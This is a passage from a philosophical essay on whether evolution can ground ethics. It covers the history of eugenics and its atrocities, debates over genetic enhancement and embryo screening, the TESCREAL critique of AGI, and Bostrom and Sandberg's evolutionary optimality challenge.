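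The bridge premise would fail even with better physics. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a living forest does, but the founders of e/acc do not advocate burning forests. They want civilisations that are "greater and smarter" and that turn energy into "utility", so they must value something besides dissipation. They also tell readers not to worry about "zombies", intelligent minds without consciousness, because such minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence for this, and Bostrom's scenarios show how competition might favour zombies instead. If it did, the founders would have to choose between consciousness and the process they want to accelerate.

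Freitas and the founders of e/acc accept the same second law of thermodynamics, so the law can't explain why they disagree about what to do. Freitas tells living beings to keep total entropy as low as possible, while the founders want to help a process that they describe as producing entropy faster. In *Ethics and Complexity*, Vidal and Heylighen suggest that physics offers so little help because its theories don't deal with agents that have goals. They expect more from the study of evolution and self-regulating systems, though that too can only explain goals, not justify them.

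### Floridi's information ethics

In *Information Ethics, Its Nature and Scope* (2006), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that everything that exists has some worth of its own, rather than ranking things by complexity or energy. This worth may be tiny, and other considerations can override it. He treats each thing as an "information object", a bundle of data together with rules for how it behaves. A chess pawn is an example, because a cork can replace the wooden piece as long as it occupies the same square and follows the same rules.

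Floridi calls the destruction or corruption of information objects "entropy", and stresses that he does not mean entropy as physicists use the term. Under his four laws, we must not cause entropy, must prevent it and remove it, and should help information objects and their whole environment to flourish. He considers entropy more fundamental than suffering.

Floridi's theory does not depend on a trend in evolution. One of his arguments, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, begins with human beings who have lost their reason, or even their brains, but whom we still respect. He concludes that rationality can't be what gives them worth, and then argues that limiting worth to animals, or to living things, would be just as arbitrary. But limiting it to beings that can suffer is not arbitrary, since such beings can be worse off from their own point of view. We may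 also have other reasons to respect a brainless body, such as the wishes of the person it belonged to.

He does appeal to a trend in ethics, saying that moral concern has widened from the citizen to the biosphere and should now widen further. This argument has the same gap as the one from evolution. People had particular reasons to extend their concern to slaves and animals, above all that both could suffer, and those reasons do not apply to stones.

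Brey (2008) objects in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* that Floridi's theory makes a human being no more valuable than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi can reply that the human being has additional worth, but Brey points out that this worth would have to come from outside the theory, which values things only as information objects. Vidal and Delahaye avoid the objection because they value depth, and a person is much deeper than a vat of toxic waste.

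### A sign of value or its source?

Brey also doubts that we must explain respect for rocks and monuments by giving them value of their own. We may respect them because they matter to people, as we take care of a stranger's wedding ring. Deep objects could matter to us for the same reason. Vidal and Delahaye defend their theory mainly by showing that it fits much of what people already value, including lives, books, scientific theories and rare species. But it would fit just as well if depth were only a sign of value rather than a source of it. Depth could be such a sign because people seldom spend years making something that nobody wants, and something we do want is hard to replace if it took years to make.

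To tell whether complexity is a source of value or only a sign of it, we need cases where complexity and other values don't occur together. Vidal and Delahaye give special importance to endangered species because nobody could recover the complexity lost with their last members. By that reasoning, the smallpox virus became more valuable as vaccination drove it towards extinction in the 1970s. They can answer that its victims were far more complex than the virus, but that doesn't settle what to do with the frozen samples that two laboratories still hold. People who debate whether to destroy the samples argue about research and the risk of an outbreak, and hardly anyone thinks the virus deserves to survive for its own sake.

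Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, tries to deal with such cases by asking us to perpetuate only "net positive" complexity. He accepts that some complex systems do harm, but he too measures the harm by its effect on other complex systems. By that measure, a virus that caused a day of agony and then left its victims exactly as they were would do almost no harm.

The newly discovered planet is the strongest example for the theory. If it had a rich web of plants and microbes but nothing that could feel, and no one would ever visit it again, many people would think it wrong to destroy it for fun. Some may be judging the destroyer's character, but others may think the loss itself would be bad. Those who think so have some reason to count organised complexity, or perhaps life, as one good among others. We would need a further argument to show that we should pursue it at the expense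 of beings who can suffer.

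## What was done in the name of the survival of the fittest?

In the first half of the twentieth century, many governments tried to improve human heredity through eugenics, which covers any attempt to change a population's heredity by controlling or influencing who has children or which children are born. Officials in several countries sterilised people they considered unfit, and doctors in Germany murdered patients. Some of those responsible said they were carrying on the work of natural selection, and some generals and politicians described wars between races as part of the struggle for existence.

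### Spencer's phrase and Darwin's worry

Spencer first used the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin adopted it five years later as another name for natural selection. Spencer's most brutal passage predates both the phrase and Darwin's theory. In 1851 he complained that well-meaning people were interfering with a natural order in which "society is constantly excreting its unhealthy, imbecile, slow, vacillating, faithless members". Ruse, who quotes this, thinks Spencer was probably not yet an evolutionist when he wrote it. Spencer had become much milder by the time of *The Data of Ethics*.

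In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that among "savages", people who are weak in body or mind soon die. Civilised people, he said, build asylums, pass poor laws and vaccinate people who would once have died of smallpox, so the weak survive and have children. He thought nobody who had bred animals would doubt that this was "highly injurious to the race of man".

Darwin believed that caring for the weak harmed the nation's heredity, but he still concluded that we ought to care for them. He wrote that we could not suppress our sympathy without damaging "the noblest part of our nature". He argued that deliberately neglecting the helpless would mean "an overwhelming present evil" for the sake of a benefit that might never come, so we must put up with the bad effects of caring for them. The only remedy he suggested was that people weak in body or mind might choose not to marry, though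 he hoped for this more than he expected it.

He also repeated the essayist W. R. Greg's comparison between a "careless, squalid, unaspiring Irishman", who has many children, and a frugal Scot, who marries late and has few. Greg feared that the "less favoured race" would outnumber the other within a dozen generations. Greg was judging the two men by some standard other than biological fitness, such as thrift or property.

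### How Galton got from nature to duty

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In *Eugenics* (Galton, 1904), he defined it for the Sociological Society in London as the science of all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race. He wanted to keep morals out of the discussion as far as possible, and explained how with a fable. A wise sparrow or rat goes round a zoo at night, asking the animals about absolute morality. Predators and prey disagree, and the cuckoo objects to praise of maternal affection, but all the animals agree that it is better to be healthy than sick, vigorous than weak, and well fitted for their part in life.

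This agreement is less useful to Galton than he thought. A sick lion may wish to be healthy and hope his cubs will be, without thinking that healthy lions should have more cubs than he does. Galton wanted "the useful classes in the community" to contribute more than their share to the next generation. But deciding which classes are useful is a moral question of the kind he hoped to avoid.

Galton's case for acting depends on two sentences. The first, "What nature does blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly, man may do providently, quickly, and kindly," could be read as a permission. The second says that because the task lies within man's power, "it becomes his duty to work in that direction". Having the power to do something doesn't by itself create a duty to do it, so Galton needed another premise. He supplied one by calling the improvement of our stock one of the highest objects we can reasonably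 attempt. That is a value judgement, and it would be just as plausible if natural selection had never improved anything.

Galton hoped that eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion", but the methods he proposed were mild. He wanted research into heredity, records of "thriving" families and social disapproval of unsuitable marriages, and he warned against overzealous and hasty action. Two doctors in the discussion doubted that anyone knew enough even for these measures. Galton had praised the Chinese custom of honouring parents for what their children achieve, and Dr Mercier asked whether we should also hang the parents of murderers. Dr Maudsley pointed out that Shakespeare's brothers had the same parents but never distinguished themselves.

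The Prussian general Friedrich von Bernhardi applied similar reasoning to war in *Germany and the Next War* (1912). In the passages Ruse quotes, Bernhardi calls war "a biological necessity", says that the weaker succumb, and concludes that war gives "a biologically just decision". The first two claims are about what happens, and neither shows that the outcome is just, since an army may win only because it has more guns.

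### Fear that selection had stopped

Bernhardi wanted the struggle to continue, but most eugenicists wanted to replace it. Dunér describes their fear that the "human stock" was degenerating. Some blamed modern comforts, which kept alive people who would once have died. Others blamed higher birth rates among groups they considered undesirable. In 1910 the socialist Sidney Webb argued that survival of the fittest was incompatible with civilisation, and that a consistent eugenist must "interfere, interfere, interfere" rather than leave things alone.

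Supporters of eugenics came from the left, the right and the centre, and many of them disliked free markets or war. If they believed that natural selection now favoured the wrong people, they could not also use its results to decide who should have children. They needed an ideal of their own, like T. H. Huxley's gardener. No one can stand outside the human race and see clearly which members to keep, and Huxley had warned that people who tried to breed humans selectively would be like pigeons trying to act as their own breeder.

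### Sterilisation in the United States

Indiana passed the first compulsory eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and more than thirty American states eventually had one. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Carrie Buck was a young woman in a state institution. Officials claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Buck said she had become pregnant when a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her daughter later made the honour roll at school and died at eight.

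Holmes reasoned that a nation may ask its best citizens to die in war, so it may ask a smaller sacrifice from people who are a burden to it. He did not argue that the state should obey natural selection. In a second argument, he compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination. But vaccination normally protects the person who receives it, whereas Carrie Buck lost the ability to have more children and gained nothing. The argument works only if the state may use one person's body for what it takes to be the good of everyone else.

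American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, about a third of them in California. Even as a way of changing heredity, the policy was often nearly useless. Suppose that a condition appears only in people who inherit a certain gene variant from both parents, and that it affects one person in 10,000. The variant then makes up 1% of the copies of that gene, because 0.01 × 0.01 is one in 10,000. About 2% of people carry a single copy and are healthy. If *q* is the variant's share at the start, and nobody with the condition ever has children, its share after *n* generations is

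*q* / (1 + *nq*)

With *q* at 0.01, halving the variant's share takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, because nearly all the copies are in healthy carriers, whom the policy would not affect. The policy would reduce a condition caused by a single inherited copy much faster. But "feeble-mindedness" was not one condition with one cause. Dunér notes that critics found the term vague, and that many of the disorders it covered came from deprivation or disease.

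Britain never legalised eugenic sterilisation. Dunér mentions opposition from Catholics and from a strong working-class movement whose members did not want to be targeted. Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Japan all went further than Britain, so such programmes did not require a dictatorship.

### Sterilisation and murder in Germany

Germany's new Nazi government issued a compulsory sterilisation law in July 1933, and it took effect the following January. Special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, decided whether to sterilise people diagnosed with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness and severe alcoholism. The most common diagnosis was congenital feeble-mindedness. Doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under the regime, and several thousand died as a result.

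In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorised selected doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. Staff of the programme, later known as T4, used gas chambers to murder about 70,000 people from hospitals and asylums. Hitler halted the gassings in August 1941 after protests, but doctors and nurses kept killing patients with drugs and starvation. Historians estimate that about 250,000 disabled people died in all. Some T4 staff later ran extermination camps in occupied Poland.

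The aim of controlling heredity can't explain the killings. Most of the victims lived in institutions and were unlikely to have children, and the state had already given itself the power to sterilise them. Those who defended the killing also cited the cost of keeping patients alive and spoke of lives not worth living. Even someone who accepted all the eugenicists' claims about inheritance would have had no reason to murder anyone.

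### Racial struggle as a justification

In January 1904 the Herero people of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rose against settlers who had been taking their land and cattle. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert, where many died of thirst, and in October he ordered his troops to shoot Herero men found within the colony's borders. He told his superiors in Berlin that the uprising was the start of a racial struggle. The Nama people rebelled too, and many prisoners from both peoples died in camps. By commonly cited estimates, the Germans killed around 65,000 of 80,000 Herero and 10,000 of 20,000 Nama, though historians dispute the figures. Germany acknowledged in 2021 that the killings were genocide.

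Europeans had long predicted that colonised peoples would disappear. In an 1881 letter that Ruse quotes, Darwin expected the "higher civilised races" to eliminate "an endless number of the lower races" before very long. He was making a forecast and did not tell anyone to bring it about. But soldiers who believe that a people is doomed may find it easier to think they are only hastening the inevitable. The Herero were not bound to die out, since Trotha needed an army to destroy them.

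Nazi officials used the language of selection in planning the murder of Europe's Jews. They and their collaborators killed about six million. The record of the January 1942 Wannsee conference describes a plan to send able-bodied Jews east as forced labourers, so that many would die. In the passage Ruse quotes, any survivors would be "the product of natural selection" and would have to be "treated accordingly", because they might otherwise start a Jewish revival.

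The Nazis planned to kill the survivors for having survived. If survival had been their standard, they would have had to admire these people. They had already decided who should live, and they used the idea of natural selection only to estimate how dangerous their remaining victims would be.

### Was Hitler a Darwinian?

Historians disagree about how much these crimes owed to Darwin. Richard Weikart argues in *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004) that German writers used Darwinism to undermine the belief that every human life is sacred, and so helped make eugenics and racial extermination respectable. He does not claim that Darwinism led inevitably to Nazism. Robert Richards, whose own evolutionary ethics rests on altruism, replied in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* (2013) that Hitler was not. He traces Hitler's racial ideas to writers such as Houston Stewart Chamberlain, who saw history as a battle between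 Aryans and Jews and rejected Darwin's theory.

Weikart can point to *Mein Kampf*, where Hitler says that people who won't fight "in this world of eternal struggle" do not deserve to live. Ruse, who quotes this, nevertheless sides largely with Richards. He thinks Bernhardi and Hitler drew mainly on German philosophy, and cites Hegel's claim that war preserves nations from corruption as wind keeps the sea from becoming foul. Hitler also feared that mixing would ruin a pure and superior race. This fear fits badly with Darwin's theory, in which species change and selection acts on variation.

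Hitler could have picked up the vocabulary of struggle from popular writers without believing, or even understanding, Darwin's account of how species arise. So Weikart is probably right that this vocabulary made cruelty easier to defend, and Richards is probably right that Darwin's theory was not the source of that cruelty. Neither claim affects whether evolution is true. Even if Hitler had studied Darwin carefully, his conclusions wouldn't have followed from anything in the *Origin*.

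Historians also dispute the term "social Darwinism". Richard Hofstadter made it famous with *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), which argued that late nineteenth-century American businessmen and conservatives used Darwin and Spencer to defend unrestrained competition. Robert Bannister answered in 1979 that few of them had argued this way, and that "social Darwinist" was mainly an insult used by their opponents. Thomas Leonard later argued that Hofstadter's book had helped create the myth and drew attention away from the many progressive reformers who supported eugenics.

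Some people did hold the views Hofstadter described. The Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote that a drunkard in the gutter "is just where he ought to be", and the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie said that competition "insures the survival of the fittest in every department". Ruse quotes both men and adds that Carnegie spent much of his fortune on public libraries, where poor but clever children could improve their chances. Two examples do not show how common the view was, and Bannister and Leonard have the better case on that question. Sidney Webb's demand for interference is also hard to reconcile with the claim that eugenics grew out of enthusiasm for free markets.

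### Julian Huxley's eugenics

Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was President of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Dunér shows that he already supported eugenics in the 1920s, when he favoured segregating and sterilising people he called feeble-minded and wanted society to have "control of the individual's right to bring children into the world". In 1929 he and a former student, the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker, planned a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but they dropped the plan because it might have been illegal.

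Huxley said that sterilisation should be voluntary, but his idea of consent was weak. In a 1931 book, Huxley, H. G. Wells and Wells's son suggested that people they called "unteachables" might be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept the operation. Someone who is poor and confined to an institution may not feel able to refuse such an offer.

Huxley also publicly opposed Nazi racial theory. He and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon argued in *We Europeans* (1935) that "race" had no scientific meaning when applied to humans. He criticised other eugenicists for class prejudice, and pointed out that poor people were shorter because they lived in worse conditions, not because they had worse genes. But he continued to suggest that ethnic groups might differ genetically in intelligence.

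Huxley called for better food, schools and housing for everyone, and Dunér argues that he saw these reforms as preparation for eugenics. If some children are well fed and others are hungry, nobody can tell from their height which parents carry genes for tallness. Once everyone grew up in similar conditions, the remaining differences would be largely inherited, and a eugenic programme could begin to work on them. Dunér doubts that Huxley thought all people matter equally, although someone who did could have proposed the same policies.

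In his later work, Huxley shifted his emphasis from the state to individuals who would choose enhancement for themselves or their children. He promoted artificial insemination with sperm from selected donors. As early as 1926 he had dismissed the image of "eugenic policemen" as a travesty.

### Eugenics without the state

Many people now defend genetic enhancement by saying that the old eugenicists' mistake was coercion. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar developed this position in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). He argues that a state should not promote one ideal of a human being but should let parents use genetic technology to improve their children's prospects according to their own values. Parents may already do this with schools, diet and music lessons, and Agar asks why a change that is acceptable when a school produces it should be forbidden when a gene does. He also sets limits,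 such as ruling out changes that leave a child fit for only one kind of life.

People objected to more than coercion in the old eugenics, and much of it was not coercive. Galton himself relied on persuasion. Dunér cites the historian Diane Paul, who noticed that both sides in today's debate prefer to describe that history as brutal state control. Opponents can then condemn a practice by calling it eugenics, and supporters can reply that the practice involves neither brutality nor the state. Dunér also finds continuities between the old eugenics and today's debate. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer proposed that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived from a selected donor, because it embodied their ideals. In 2003 Nick Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whose enhancements had made it bright, beautiful and healthy.

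The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects that a person whose parents designed her may be unable to see herself as the author of her own life. Agar's defenders can answer that nobody chooses her own genes or her first school. Michael Sandel objects to the wish for mastery over children, whether or not it restricts them. Disability advocates add that if parents routinely screen out a condition, the people who still have it may face more prejudice and receive less help.

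Freedom to choose can also shrink in practice. If every other family at a school has enhanced its children, parents who decline may fear that their own will be left behind. Enhancing a trait such as height may be wasted effort, because nobody stands out when everyone is five centimetres taller. Intelligence is different, because a clever doctor helps her patients even if all the other doctors are equally clever.

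### Screening embryos for intelligence

Parents can already make a limited choice of this sort. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each. Researchers have found thousands of gene variants with tiny statistical links to intelligence test scores or years of schooling. A *polygenic score* combines these links into a prediction for each embryo. By 2025 American companies including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling embryo reports that covered intelligence. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against using polygenic scores to select embryos in ordinary practice, because their benefits were unproven.

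The gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one depends on how much the score predicts and how many embryos there are. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, it is roughly

gain = 15 × √(*R*²/2) × *k*

- *R*² is the share of the differences between people in general that the score predicts.
- The division by 2 is there because embryos from the same couple differ genetically about half as much, measured by variance, as unrelated people do.
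- *k* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group exceeds the average. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

If the score predicts 5% of the differences in IQ, choosing among five embryos gains an average of about 2.8 IQ points, and choosing among ten gains about 3.7. If it predicts 10%, the average gains are 3.9 and 5.2 points. In 2019, Shai Carmi's group estimated a similar average gain of about 2.5 points. The child with the best score could still easily turn out less clever than a brother or sister. Scores can also look better than they are, because parents who pass on certain variants may also provide more books. Most scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because the original studies mostly included people of European descent.

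No one is sterilised or killed when a couple picks an embryo, and a gain of a few IQ points doesn't create a new species. But ranking embryos by intelligence encourages parents to treat a weak prediction about one trait as a measure of which child is better. Parents may have good reasons to want a clever child, but they can't use the score to determine how much a few expected IQ points should matter compared with a difference in disease risk. They would still need to decide that themselves.

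### Does artificial general intelligence descend from eugenics?

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the charge of eugenics to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task. They argue that many of the people trying to build it belong to a family of movements they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states their thesis strongly, tracing the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition and holding that racism, sexism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among the people pursuing it.

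*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the evidence Gebru and Torres give for linking the seven TESCREAL movements to eugenics. They distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control breeding, from a second wave that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to promise improvements within a single generation. They connect the movements to the first wave through transhumanism, which eugenicists developed. They also cite overlapping membership, shared hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ, and offensive statements by prominent figures. They accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views.

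In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions shared in Silicon Valley, such as the belief that human minds are not unique. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* complains more broadly that a critic can discredit anything by grouping it with enough bad things. For example, someone could attack a particular atheist by citing how many people godless regimes have killed.

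Transhumanism has a real historical link to eugenics, but the link is too weak to support the charge against it. Julian Huxley named transhumanism and led a eugenics society. However, Dunér finds that later transhumanists grew less inclined to refer to him, and she thinks the broader trends would probably have taken the same course without him. An idea's origins also prove little about its worth. Several pioneers of modern statistics were eugenicists, and so were some of the most effective campaigners for birth control. Marie Stopes, who campaigned for contraception in Britain, belonged to the Eugenics Society, but people don't conclude from this that women should give up contraception.

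Some of Gebru and Torres's claims don't depend on AGI's historical links to eugenics. They argue that nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system meant to do everything, because the tests have to start from what the system should and should not do. Engineers would have to take this argument seriously whatever the field's history. Their claim that people in the field hold discriminatory attitudes is also about the present. Quotations can establish it for the individuals quoted, but showing that such attitudes are widespread, or that the wish to build AGI depends on them, would take other evidence.

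The history gives good reason to distrust programmes that rank people and use the ranking to decide how others may treat them. The people who drew up the scales put themselves near the top, and those at the bottom had little chance to object. Carrie Buck's official diagnosis was wrong, but the Court would have wronged her even if the diagnosis had been correct, because a person with a low score on an intelligence test still has a claim to decide what happens to her body.

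That danger remains when the state stops giving orders. Suppose a government offers every couple free embryo screening for intelligence, and later reduces its support for children with learning disabilities on the grounds that their parents could have avoided having them. The government would have forced nobody to do anything, but it would have started to treat some children as mistakes, and those children would get less support because of a choice they had no part in.

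## Can evolution guide enhancement without choosing its aims?

Some opponents of enhancement also appeal to nature, arguing that because human beings naturally forget things, grow tired and die, we ought to stay that way. This argument has the same gap as the one from increasing intelligence. It needs its own bridge premise, that we ought to keep human beings as nature made them, and hardly anyone accepts this premise without exceptions. For most of history, it was natural for nearly half of all children to die before they grew up, and few people regret that medicine changed this.

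Martínez de Pisón Cavero (2023), in *¿El retorno de la falacia naturalista?* ("The return of the naturalistic fallacy?"), calls this a reversed naturalistic fallacy because it infers what we must not do from what human nature supposedly is. He finds it in the work of Francis Fukuyama, Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas, among others, though he thinks some of their criticisms have merit. The charge fits some of these critics much better than others.

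### Which critics rely on nature?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama relies most on the idea of human nature. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he defined it as the behaviour and characteristics typical of our species because of our genes, and he based human rights on it. He thought that if we ignore everything accidental about a person, such as wealth or skin colour, something remains that deserves respect, which he called "Factor X". He described it as a combination of reason, language, emotion and other capacities, and thought genetic engineering might disrupt it.

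Fukuyama thought that philosophers made too much of the is-ought gap, since human wants and emotions constantly connect facts with values. They do, but people also want better memories and longer lives. To dismiss those wants, he has to show that some natural traits deserve protection and others don't. He can't show this by appealing to what is typical of the species, because violence is typical of it too. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* reports that he answered "Absolutely" when someone asked him whether a government has the right to tell its citizens that they have to die. But a government that enforced a natural lifespan would need a better reason than that it was natural.

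Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, is more careful in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003). He declines to draw a moral line between healing and enhancing. For example, helping a sixty-year-old man keep playing professional ice hockey might restore a natural ability and still be a dubious use of medicine. He also thinks the usual worries about safety and unfair advantage miss the main issue.

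Some of his other worries have nothing to do with nature. He imagines a drug called "erotogenin" that perfectly mimics falling in love, and says it would matter to him if a woman loved him only because she had taken it. People can share that worry whatever they think is natural, because they want others to love them for who they are. Nature matters more in what he says about death. In a remark that The New Atlantis quotes, he calls the finitude of life "a blessing for every individual", and he argues that people who know their time is limited live more seriously. But Kass saw that nature also gives us smallpox and Alzheimer's disease, so he held that what is given can guide us only if it is also good, which concedes the is-ought gap. His case depends on whether much longer lives would be shallower, and he can't settle that by pointing out that human beings have always died.

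In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) objects mainly to the attitude of parents who design a child. He thinks they show a "drive to mastery" and lose what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden", a willingness to accept what we did not choose. He thinks this would spoil their relationship with the child even if they never became tyrants. His premise, that parents ought to love their children whatever talents the children have, is a value claim, so the is-ought gap is no objection to it. Someone might still doubt that choosing a gene makes parents love a child less.

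Sandel relies on nature when he explains which treatments are acceptable. Healing, he writes, "does not desecrate nature but honors it", because it allows a child's natural capacities to flourish. Two children might forget most of what they read, one because of a head injury and the other because she inherited a poor memory. If the same drug would help both, Sandel's distinction between healing and enhancement supports giving it to the first child and casts doubt on giving it to the second, who needs it just as much. He could reply that a very poor memory is a disability, but then the child's need would justify the treatment, whether or not the drug restored anything natural.

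Habermas relies on nature least, despite the title of his book, *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). His worry that a designed person may not see herself as the author of her own life comes from a concern for equality. A girl can argue with parents who want her to be a musician, and she can give up the piano, but she can't argue with a gene they chose for her. If chance determines her genes, no other person has made that decision. Habermas accepts genetic treatment that prevents extreme suffering because we can assume the child would agree to it. He values the difference between what has grown and what someone has made because he thinks freedom depends on it. Martínez de Pisón Cavero's charge therefore mostly doesn't apply to him. A better objection is that he may be wrong about the facts, since a woman with a chosen gene for good memory might feel as free as her neighbours.

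Kass also briefly mentions a practical reason to be wary of changing nature. Anything powerful enough to improve one part of the body can probably harm another, because the body is "a highly complex yet integrated whole". This is a prediction, so evolutionary biology can help us test it.

### Why have we not evolved it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn this worry into a method. They compare evolution to an engineer far more skilled than we are. Anyone who wants to improve on the engineer's work should be able to explain why the improvement is missing, so they ask of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They know that evolution is not an engineer, and they look for the places where the comparison fails, because we might do better there. They describe three kinds of answer.

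Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a person whose brain used still more energy might have starved in a bad season, however clever she was. Many people now have more food than is good for them. A treatment that gave them more mental energy and made them burn more calories could therefore help them today, although it would have harmed their ancestors.

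Another answer is that natural selection favoured something different from what we want. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Our bodies could probably have evolved to produce a similar substance, so greater compassion presumably reduced fitness. Compassionate people may have spared enemies who later attacked them, or helped others who could never repay them. If we think that sparing enemies and helping strangers are good, we can explain why the drug's effect did not evolve and still want the drug.

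This answer requires a standard that evolution did not provide, because the compassion drug would make people worse if judged by fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg list traits that may be good for individuals or for society, such as friendship, musicality and honesty, but they say that readers could substitute other lists. A dictator's list could include obedience. People who obeyed every ruler probably left fewer descendants than people who put their own families first, which would explain why we did not evolve to be so obedient. An obedience drug would then pass the test in the same way as the compassion drug, which would show that it might work but not that the dictator ought to use it.

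The remaining answer is that natural selection could not have produced the improvement. A person who inherits one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant has some protection against malaria, while a person with two copies has sickle-cell disease, which can be fatal. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. But even if every adult did, about a quarter of their children would inherit two copies and another quarter would inherit none. Doctors could avoid this by screening embryos and choosing those with one copy. Whether they should is a further question, since vaccines and bed nets also protect children, without selecting embryos.

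If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise us to suspect a hidden drawback. For example, researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in memory, and the mice learned faster and remembered things for longer. But these mice, nicknamed "Doogie", were also more sensitive to pain (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*), which watching them solve mazes would not have revealed.

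### Is evolution a good engineer?

In *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2011) say it is badly mistaken to compare evolution to a master engineer. They argue that constraints prevent natural selection from producing much of what people rightly value, and that it destroys life and causes suffering on a massive scale. Deliberate genetic change could overcome many of those constraints. According to *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, Powell and Buchanan list a dozen deficiencies of evolution, including many examples of poor design.

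An engineer would not have left humans unable to make vitamin C. *The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* recounts Buchanan's point that our ancestors lost this ability about forty million years ago because of a random mutation. Sailors on long voyages later died of scurvy as a result. *Tinkering with genes and embryos* quotes a 1977 lecture in which the biologist François Jacob criticised the comparison of evolution to an engineer. He said that an engineer works to a plan with materials made for the purpose, whereas evolution works like a tinkerer who uses whatever is available.

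Powell and Buchanan also object to using a trait's evolutionary history as a guide to enhancement. They argue that the method wrongly assumes natural selection has brought our traits close to the best possible design, and that the reason a trait spread in the past is indirect and sometimes misleading evidence of what will happen if we change it now. They would rather study how genes and traits affect one another as a body develops.

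Bostrom and colleagues reply to the first objection that their method looks for ways in which evolution is *not* optimal. If we overrate evolution's work, we will raise too many false alarms, and we can be more confident in a proposal that passes anyway. This is a good reply to the first objection but not to the second, because knowing a trait's history can also lead us to approve a change we should reject. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them flew. Someone who knew only this might conclude that a bird in a heated aviary doesn't need its feathers, overlooking their use in flight.

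The two positions have more in common than this suggests. Powell and Buchanan accept that appeals to the wisdom of nature contain a "kernel of truth", and they want rules of caution for genetic modification. Bostrom and colleagues say that nobody would need their method if we fully understood the biology. They disagree about what to do until then. Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution if nobody can explain why we lack a trait, unless there is other good evidence that the change is safe. Powell and Buchanan see no general presumption against deliberate genetic change and think we have good moral reason to pursue it. For changes that parents would pass on to their children, the more cautious rule seems better, because a mistake might not show up for decades.

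Powell and Buchanan base their moral reason for enhancement on an open appeal to human well-being as well as on the faults of evolution. Badly designed organs give us a reason to change them only if we care about the people who have them. The appeal to well-being therefore supplies the bridge premise their argument needs to get from facts about evolution to a conclusion about what we ought to do.

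### Is enhancement "directed evolution"?

Supporters of enhancement often describe it as a new kind of evolution. *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law*, published in The New Atlantis, quotes the bioethicist John Harris, who speaks of replacing "natural selection with deliberate selection" and Darwinian evolution with "enhancement evolution". Andrew Askland objected to this description in a 2011 article, "The Misnomer of Transhumanism as Directed Evolution", arguing that evolution has no goals, whereas transhumanists choose theirs.

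The name matters because it can suggest that enhancement continues a process already under way, and so needs less justification. It is also often inaccurate. A drug that improves someone's memory does not count as evolution, because it does not change the genes her children will inherit.

Editing the genes of embryos is a harder case. *Human enhancement* points out that large-scale editing would probably affect human evolution, much as medicine and clean water have already changed the pressures on our survival. Askland could accept this, because an action can affect evolution without being a form of it. Contraception, for example, affects which genes become more common, but hardly anyone uses it for that purpose. The term "directed evolution" is accurate in biochemistry, where researchers mutate an enzyme, keep the versions that work best and repeat the process, but even there the researchers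 decide what the enzyme should do.

### A pill for sleeping less

We can test the method's limits with a hypothetical pill that lets people sleep four hours a night instead of seven without feeling tired. Each user would gain about 55,000 waking hours over fifty years, or nearly nine years of seventeen-hour days. Why did our ancestors not evolve to sleep so little?

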